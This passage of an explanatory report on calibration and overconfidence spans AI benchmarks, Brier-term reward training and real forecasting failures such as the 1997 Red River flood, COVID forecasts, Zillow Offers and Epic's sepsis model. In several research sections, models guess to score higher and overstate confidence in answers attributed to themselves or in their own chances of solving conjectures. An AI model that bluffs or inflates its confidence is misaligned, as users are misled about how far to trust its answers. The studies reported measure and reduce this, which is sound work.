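If two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one that responds "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60. The one that guesses scores about 68, so a leaderboard would rank it higher despite its roughly 32 false statements. An honest but vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" also earns nothing when the test requires a date.

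Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood. They therefore doubt that adding more tests for false statements will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

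Their remedy is to change the existing tests and tell the model the rule in advance. It should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guesser's expected score then falls to 60 + 8 − 96 = −28, while the candid model keeps its 60. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

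The threshold has to be in the instructions because the right amount of caution depends on it. A model tuned for a test that deducts 1 point per mistake would answer too often on one that deducts 9. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can adjust to both tests.

The argument shows what a test-taker should do to maximize its marks, but not how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from benchmarks. There are other likely causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research finding that reward models, the programs that score responses in place of human raters during post-training, often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

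### Training with a Brier term

A threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below one level. Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to give both an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is correct. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

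One might worry that a model would learn to give absurd answers with 0% confidence, since those are perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives

expected reward = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The proof fails for the logarithmic score. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would yield an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0.

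They tried the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from different paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other sets of questions. The gaps are again in percentage points:

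| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Accuracy on other sets | Gap on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same model, with a second model rating its answers | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers had a gap equal to its error rate on both tests, as it would if it had stated 100% confidence every time. The Brier term removed nearly all of the gap on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. With training on mathematics problems, the gap similarly fell from 26 points to 10.

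Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. A forecaster who gave every answer 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

Changing the reward narrowed the gap far more than asking for more reflection did. Telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier term had a gap of 9 points even without that analysis.

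The 21-point gap on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of those question sets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%. A variant trained first on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis and then on mathematics reduced the gap on other subjects to 18 points, but it was less accurate on those subjects than the untrained model.

### Overconfidence in its own answers

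Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this with all four options for each question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

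Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings. The increase in stated percentages was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. Confidence across the four options should have added up to 100%, but the average total across the models was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

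The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and questions without fixed options. In GPT-5.2, a more recent commercial model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Asking a chatbot how sure it is of the answer it just gave is therefore the less favorable of the two ways to ask.

A simple way to improve calibration is to paste the answer into a new message as if the user had proposed it. In the open models, this often brought calibration close to that of the base model. But it is only a partial fix, because total confidence in the four options still averaged at least 135% instead of 100%.

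### Eighty-seven conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the most recent model in this evidence, on research mathematics in August 2026. The researchers asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then worked on the conjectures until 1 September, with access to the research literature and computing tools.

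Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that were already settled and five others with faulty wording. The model had listed five of the eight settled ones as open. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions among the remaining 87 conjectures, but the system solved 9.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
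| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that saying 50% every time would have scored. One recurring mistake was treating a plausible simplification of a problem as nearly a proof. For example, the conjecture rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that the system could not prove.

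The ratings still seem to have been somewhat informative. The system solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A solved conjecture had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could reasonably use such ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, without taking the percentages at face value.

But the evidence for the ranking is weak. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links, the 95% interval for the 71% figure ran from 41% to 91%, which includes chance. They also did not fix the effort spent per problem, so the higher-rated conjectures may have received more. Computer-checked proofs support all nine results, but several of the proofs assume known geometric facts.

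Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because conjectures whose difficulty it underestimated were more likely to meet the 50% threshold. Its probabilities might be less inflated on problems chosen by someone else. But the same selection effect arises when people ask a model which tasks it can handle.

Models can do much better when they are given comparable cases. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and three open models estimate how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each estimate, the model received descriptions of the agents and every success rate except the one it had to estimate. Each model acted as a panel of five simulated experts, whose estimates were averaged. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true rates by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, and their calibration error was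 at most 4.1 points.

The "plausibility ranges" that the simulated experts gave with those estimates were less reliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had not asked for a particular coverage, and they warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. But a user who treated them as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong at least one time in five.

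### When the user wants a precise number

People who commission forecasts often press for a single number. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) presented several models with a business dilemma of this kind, in which stakeholders want a precise forecast of a highly unstable process. The firm can either give them an "artificially precise" forecast or give a range and explain why precision would mislead. In a second dilemma, stakeholders want a simple story that leaves out the uncertainty.

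GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two smaller commercial models, recommended the candid option in all 50 tries at each dilemma. They still did so when Park added pressure from shareholders, a looming bankruptcy or competitors who had already chosen the other option.

Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B's advice more candid. When the choice was between a precise forecast and a range, the base model recommended the range in 62% of tries, but in only 40% when the firm faced bankruptcy. The post-trained model recommended it every time. It was less consistent about whether to leave out the uncertainty, recommending the full analysis in 66% of tries, or 54% under pressure from shareholders. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made the same model's probabilities less calibrated.

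The models Park tested only had to recommend candor, which is easier than practicing it. They answered with a single letter, and the wording of the options made the honest one fairly obvious. A more direct test would be to demand a single figure for something uncertain and check whether the model gives it without a warning.

The conjecture study comes closer to such a test. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model for 100 problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. It could have replied that it knew of only a few, but it listed all 100 with a percentage for each, and most of the percentages were far too high.

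## How have overconfident models failed in use?

A model that wrongly predicts it will solve a conjecture wastes little more than computing time, but overconfident forecasts do more harm when people use them to build flood defences, plan for an epidemic, buy houses or monitor hospital patients. Four such cases are fairly well documented. The oldest involves a conventional river model rather than machine learning, but it is the clearest example of people treating a reasonable forecast as certain.

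### Forty-nine feet

In February 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast how high the Red River would rise that spring at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, on the Minnesota bank. It predicted a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet (15 metres) with normal precipitation. The river crested at 54.35 feet. The flood did about $3.6 billion of damage in and around the two cities, though it directly killed nobody (National Weather Service, 1998). MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that it forced most of the cities' 60,000 residents to leave.

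The 49-foot figure was roughly a median, a level with a 50% chance of being exceeded. *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of the disaster, counts 12 such outlooks between 1980 and 1997, and the river reached or passed the higher figure in 6 of them. As a median, 49 feet was therefore well calibrated, as far as such a short record can show.

Many people read the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. On 8 April the *Grand Forks Herald* wrote that the experts were "still forecasting a maximum 49-foot crest". *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes this line from an analysis by the policy researcher Roger Pielke. The outlook never included a numerical range. Its qualifications were verbal, and the newspaper's wording left them out.

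The agency also repeated the 49-foot figure in February, March and after a blizzard in early April, and its reviewers concluded that the repetition made the number seem more certain. The figure also did not sound alarming, because it was only 0.2 feet above the record from 1979, a flood the city had survived.

The river model had a separate fault. Such models calculate how much water will pass a point each second, and forecasters convert that flow into a height with a *rating curve*, a graph based on past measurements. The 1997 flood went beyond the top of the graph for East Grand Forks, so the software extended the curve with a logarithmic formula. The water stood about 3.8 feet higher than the model and the extended curve implied. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* describes a later analysis that attributed 2.0 feet of the difference to the river's very gentle slope,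 0.8 to bridges and 0.4 to an underestimate of the peak flow, leaving 0.6 unexplained.

The two published scenarios differed only in precipitation. Neither allowed for a wetter spring than normal or for an error in the curve. As forecasters realized that the curve was wrong, they raised their forecast in steps, from 50 feet on 14 April to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. Crews kept preparing to add one more foot to the emergency levees until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings and higher neighborhoods.

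A range based on past errors could have helped. Those errors were about 10% in Pielke's analysis, so a range around the 49-foot outlook would have reached almost 54 feet. But people might not have used the range well. In interviews after the flood, some users told the agency they wanted a single best estimate, some would have accepted a range only if it was narrow, and others would have used only its highest value.

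The agency's reviewers recommended a nationwide system that would run a river model through many possible weather patterns to give the probability of each crest. These runs would have covered the missing wet scenario, but they would all have shared the error in the rating curve unless forecasters varied the curve as well.

### When the epidemic turned

Epidemic forecasters published numerical ranges during the COVID-19 pandemic, but most of these ranges were too narrow. Dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into an ensemble. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ensemble in its official communications.

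Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked 28 models' forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Half of the models had 95% ranges that contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. These are some of the results:

| Model | Outcomes inside the 95% range | Outcomes inside the 50% range | Error score (baseline = 1, lower is better) |
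|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Baseline (deaths stay at last week's level) | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The error score improves when ranges are narrower and worsens when outcomes fall outside them. The USC model beat the baseline by 25% on this score, although nearly half of the outcomes fell outside its 95% ranges. It was both informative and overconfident. A hospital that treated the top of the model's range as a plausible worst case would have had little protection.

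The ensemble's coverage looks fairly good on average, but the models tended to forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. In some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges.

Forecasts of new cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. Deaths follow cases, so death forecasters could use reported cases as an early signal, but case forecasters had no such signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. The share of reported numbers that fell within the 95% ranges dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Because of these repeated failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the ensemble's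 95% ranges missed the reported number in most places at every lead time.

The models were overconfident partly because their ranges left out uncertainty about their assumptions. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every way the epidemic might change, but Cramer and colleagues write that most models depended on assumptions about future policy and behavior. Only 7 of the 28 explicitly assumed that distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period. The range from a model that depends on such assumptions describes how much deaths might vary if they hold. Combining models captured some of the missing uncertainty because the teams made different assumptions.

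Forecasts may also have changed the behavior they depended on. If a forecast of 1,000 deaths persuades people to stay at home and 600 die, the forecast will look too high even though it was useful. Cramer and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure it. If people had heeded warnings of a surge, forecasts would have been too high during the rise. They were mostly too low, so this feedback is unlikely to be the main explanation.

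Neither study connects a narrow range to a particular bed shortage or death, so the harm is less certain than at Grand Forks. Better calibration would have given planners a fairer idea of how bad the next month could be, but not of when the wave would turn. In Louisiana and Michigan, the ensemble's ranges covered at least 95% of outcomes during the waves the researchers examined, but only because they were very wide. For cases, the flat baseline beat most teams during rises and falls simply because its ranges were wider. Adaptive conformal methods would have widened the other teams' ranges, but only after the misses had begun.

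### Thousands of houses in one market

Zillow, an American property website, started buying, renovating and reselling homes through a program called Zillow Offers. The program made money only if the company could forecast each home's resale price. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced it was closing the program and cutting about 25% of its workforce.

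The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet finished buying. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

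Zillow's announcement contains no error rate for the price forecasts, so Barton's statement is the main evidence that the company was overconfident. Zillow also had trouble renovating and reselling homes fast enough, which it gave as the main reason its revenue from homes was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow first blamed a labor shortage, but that it soon became clear the company had also misread an overheated pandemic market.

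Errors on individual houses matter much less to such a business than errors that affect all of them. Shortly before the closure, Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. If the forecast for each home has a typical error of 10% and the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error on the whole portfolio is only about $3.3 million. If the whole market is instead 5% below the forecast, the company loses $140 million.

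Accurate ranges for individual homes would therefore not have been enough, because their misses could still have happened all at once, like those of the conformal temperature ranges. Zillow also needed a good estimate of how far all its prices might move together, so that it could buy fewer homes or offer less for them. That would probably have reduced the loss, since Barton said he closed the program because growing it would make earnings too volatile.

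Sellers may have added to Zillow's losses by choosing which offers to accept. If a company's estimates are $20,000 too high for half of the houses and $20,000 too low for the rest, they are right on average. But if the company offers what it estimates, and owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value, it overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Real owners know less than this, and Zillow's announcement does not separate this effect from the change in the market.

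### The optimizer's curse

The same thing can happen without any sellers, when someone compares several options and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are all worth nothing. Each estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the analyst recommends the project with the highest estimate, which is usually too high. On average it is $850,000 too high, so the buyer gets that much less than expected.

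The disappointment shrinks when one project really is better than the others, because the analyst then picks it for its merits more often than for its error. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced numbers that a faulty simulation had made too small:

| Gap between each project and the next best (in standard deviations of the error) | Chance of picking the best project | Average disappointment (same units) |
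|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to more disappointment, on average, when there are more options. With 30 equally good options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A developer who tries 30 versions of a forecasting model on a short record and keeps the best performer should expect a similar letdown. The language model that listed the conjectures it rated itself most able to solve had also selected ones where it overestimated its ability.

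Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for such options, and to move unreliable estimates further. If the true values of comparable projects follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation τ, and an estimate *V* has an error with standard deviation σ, then

corrected estimate = *m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose comparable projects are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A rough estimate puts project A at 10, with a standard error of 3, and a careful one puts project B at 8, with a standard error of 1. Adjusting each estimate toward the average according to its error gives about 6.5 for A and 7.4 for B, so the better choice changes from A to B and the expected payoff falls from 10 to 7.4.

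Estimates are calibrated when projects estimated at 10, for example, turn out to be worth 10 on average. The analyst's original estimates were instead right on average for projects of a given true value. If estimates are calibrated and the projects are independent of one another, picking the project with the highest estimate causes no disappointment on average. Calibrating the estimates is difficult because finding *m* and τ requires a record of comparable projects. For a new kind of project, somebody has to guess them.

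### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

A hospital that buys a risk model based on its developer's tests can also be disappointed. With one widely used sepsis model, a major reason was that the tests didn't measure what the hospital needed.

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the medical records company Epic Systems that gives patients a score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

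Sepsis prediction models are usually judged by how often they score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic claimed 76% to 83% for its model in a fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found 63%.

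Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. With the alert threshold set at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, identified 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it identified. Only 183 involved late treatment, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. These figures measure missed cases and unhelpful alerts, but not how many patients, if any, were harmed because staff relied on the score.

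Epic developed the model using a definition of sepsis based on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting their suspicion, which doesn't help them.

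Later work supports that explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded by raising the question of where a hospital sets its alert threshold. A lower threshold would have found more of the missed patients but also caused more false alarms, and it would not have made the scores better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic also said its customers could see the model's formula and accuracy data.

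Finding more of the missed sepsis patients would have required better discrimination, not better calibration. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert and 5% of those without. If the software had displayed those percentages instead of an alert, its output would have been calibrated, and staff would have known how little an alert meant.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong later led a test of it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For the comparison of alerts, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

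| Measure | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patient scored higher than a patient without it | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86% on the first measure, and three of the four health systems matched or exceeded that. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic switched to a clinical definition of sepsis to train the new version. The four-system study judged the model by the same definition, so part of the gain may come from that change. But the revised model also beat the original when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

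Most of the revised model's alerts are still false alarms, and its accuracy depends on what a hospital uses it to predict. When the model is used to predict sepsis within the next four hours, staff have to check between 24 and 69 scores above the threshold for each one that proves right. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely use another's threshold. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations were using the revised model in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

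## What can a system report when no single probability is defensible?

Better use of past errors would have reduced the overconfidence of the Grand Forks and pandemic forecasts. It helps less when the record is short and reasonable models disagree, as they do about extreme floods on the Kamp River. A system can then average the models' estimates into one probability, report how far apart the estimates are, or decline to give a number.

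### When two 50% forecasts differ

The two coin owners from the opening section both put the chance of heads at 50%, one after thousands of tosses and the other without ever tossing his bent coin. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) mentions the common complaint that a person who knows nothing gives the same forecast as one who knows that the odds are even.

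Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of heads for a coin that tests have shown to be fair, and another gives 50% for a bent coin whose bias he doesn't know. The difference doesn't matter for a single toss, but it does for ten. The tested coin has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If the second person treats every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely, he should put that chance at 1 in 11. After ten heads, the first person will still say 50% for the next toss, while the second should say 92%. An insurer or a house buyer exposed to many outcomes at once therefore needs to know whether a 50% forecast reflects a well-tested chance or an unknown one.

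The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people care about the difference even on a single draw. His example is the urn from the opening section, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

| The bet pays on | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance of winning |
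|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because both of its bets win on yellow. A strict believer in single probabilities calls this a mistake. Ellsberg thought it was a reasonable response to not knowing the mixture, because in each pair people picked the bet whose odds they knew.

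### What a range does to a choice

An *imprecise probability* is a belief expressed as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such models have a long history (Bradley, 2014, *Imprecise probabilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For a yes-or-no event, the set is often a range, such as "between 10% and 40%". This range covers possible values of the probability itself, unlike the temperature ranges from conformal prediction, which cover possible outcomes.

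The simplest rule for choosing with such a set is that one option is better than another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, so the expected loss without protection is between 10 and 40. A user who can buy protection for 5 has a threshold of 0.05 under the cost-loss rule and should buy it, whichever probability is right. If protection costs 50, the user should not buy it. If it costs 25, it is worth buying at a probability of 0.4 but not at 0.1, so neither option counts as better.

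The first two users would have received the same advice from a single forecast of 0.25. But a user whose protection costs 20 would have taken that forecast as clear advice to buy, without learning that some reasonable models imply the opposite.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also produce beliefs that none of them holds. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with two experts who agree that two events are independent. One expert gives the events probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 80%. In the average of the two opinions, the first event has a 50% chance overall but a 56% chance if the second event happens, so the events are no longer independent.

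Someone who has to choose anyway needs a further rule. The best known is *maximin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived in 1989 from a list of conditions on a person's preferences. The user works out the expected result of each option under every distribution in the set, notes the lowest figure for each option, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the user chooses the option *a* that maximizes

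min over *p* in the set of E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)],

where *u*(*a*) is the value of the result. The rule reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's example. The lowest expected winnings are about $33 on red and nothing on black, and about $67 on "black or yellow" against $33 on "red or yellow".

One condition behind the rule is a preference for hedging. A $100 bet on black alone or yellow alone might have no chance of winning. Splitting the bet equally between them replaces that unknown chance with a known two-thirds probability of winning $50.

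In the flood example, maximin compares the cost of protection, 25, with the expected loss at the upper end of the range, 40, so the user buys protection. Because the rule ignores the rest of the range, it gives the same advice for 10% to 40% as for 39% to 40%, and a user given a range of 0 to 100% would pay almost anything up to the full loss. A less extreme rule, the *Hurwicz criterion*, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight *w* on the worst case, the weighted loss for the 10% to 40% range is 10 + 30*w*, so the user buys protection at 25 if *w* is more than one half. A forecast cannot supply *w*, because it expresses the user's attitude to being wrong.

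### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

A track record can show that ranges were too narrow, for example if events given 10% to 40% happen 60% of the time over many cases. It is much less able to show that ranges were too wide, since a system that always reports "0 to 100%" will never fail this test. Evaluators need a score that rewards ranges for being as narrow as the evidence allows and no narrower, just as proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the single probability they believe.

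The obvious ways to score a probability range fail. One is to average the Brier scores at its two ends. A range of 10% to 40% then gets 0.585 if the event happens and 0.085 if it doesn't. A plain forecast of 25% gets 0.5625 and 0.0625, which is lower and therefore better in both cases, so no forecaster should report the range. Another is to score only the end that turned out closer to the outcome. A range of 0% to 100% then always gets a perfect score, so even forecasters with precise beliefs would do best to report that range.

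Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a version of the Brier score that works for forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In the 2012 journal version, they proved that no strictly proper score exists if it must be a single number, change continuously with the forecast, and ensure that no other forecast beats an honest one in every possible outcome.

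A picture shows why. Any report on a yes-or-no event earns two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so we can plot the report as a point. The single probabilities from 0 to 100% form an unbroken curve, which bends towards zero if the score is strictly proper. A range also gets a point, and there are only three places to put it:

- If the point is above the curve, some single probability has a lower penalty in both cases, and the forecaster should report that instead.
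- If it is on the curve, the range earns exactly what some single probability earns, so there is no reason to prefer the range.
- If it is below the curve, a forecaster who believes in some single probability expects to do better by reporting the range.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) sets a stricter requirement and reaches a starker result. An honest range must score at least as well as any other report under every probability inside it, and the only scoring rules that meet this requirement give every report the same score. A forecaster who has no idea honestly reports "0 to 100%", which includes every probability, so that report must score at least as well as any other, whatever happens. But a forecaster who is sure that the probability is 30% must also expect to score at least as well by reporting 30% as by reporting "0 to 100%". Both conditions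 can hold only if the two reports always score the same, and the same reasoning applies to every other report.

### Why training doesn't teach a model its own ignorance

These theorems assume a forecaster who already has a range of probabilities and needs a reason to report it. An AI system first has to learn that range. A popular method, also used in the system of Dai and colleagues, trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities. A wide distribution means that the network has little relevant information.

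Bengs and colleagues show that the usual way of fitting such a network to outcomes fails. It penalizes the network by the average score of the probabilities in its distribution. After seven heads in ten tosses, a network might put half its weight on a 60% chance of heads and half on 80%. Its average Brier score is then 0.10 if the next toss is heads and 0.50 if it is tails. With all its weight on 70%, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49. Spreading the weight increases the penalty in both cases, so training removes the spread. After a single toss that lands heads, the network minimizes its penalty by putting all its weight on a 100% chance of heads.

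A common remedy adds a bonus for spread, multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues proved that too small a weight leaves the network certain from the start, while too large a weight keeps it uncertain however much data it gets. Their proofs leave open a possible band of suitable values in between. They also ran simulations with two coins, using the Brier score. The figures below measure the reported spread on a scale from 0 (certainty) to about 10 (total ignorance), after 1,000 tosses. The last row, which is not from their paper, is a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with every bias equally likely:

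| Weight on spread (λ) | Fair coin | Coin that lands heads 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Bayesian calculation | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The ignorance the network reports depends far more on the weight the developer sets than on the coin. A weight of 0.5 gives about the right spread for the fair coin but too much for the biased one, while a weight of 0.1 gives about the right spread for the biased coin but too little for the fair one. To choose the right weight, the developer would have to know the bias, which is what the network is supposed to learn.

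A learner's ignorance about a probability depends on what it assumed and how much data it has seen, so it has no true value that outcomes could reveal, as the probability itself does. Bengs and colleagues therefore think a system has to learn about its ignorance in a Bayesian way, starting from a stated assumption that affects how much uncertainty it reports. After thousands of tosses of one coin, that assumption stops mattering. But a model usually sees each exact situation at most once, so it has to rely on data from similar cases. On a day unlike any in the training data, the ignorance it reports comes mostly from its designers' assumptions.

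### Ways round the impossibility

Seidenfeld and his colleagues proposed one way around this problem themselves. Instead of a single number, they used two scores, with the second only breaking ties in the first.

In 2025 Schervish and colleagues suggested keeping an ordinary proper score but having the forecaster list each individual probability they would be content to have scored. What the list reveals depends on how the forecaster chooses. If two models give 10% and 40%, and the forecaster accepts any forecast that is best under at least one of them, the list contains only those two numbers. If the forecaster accepts any forecast that no other forecast beats under both models, the list also includes every probability in between.

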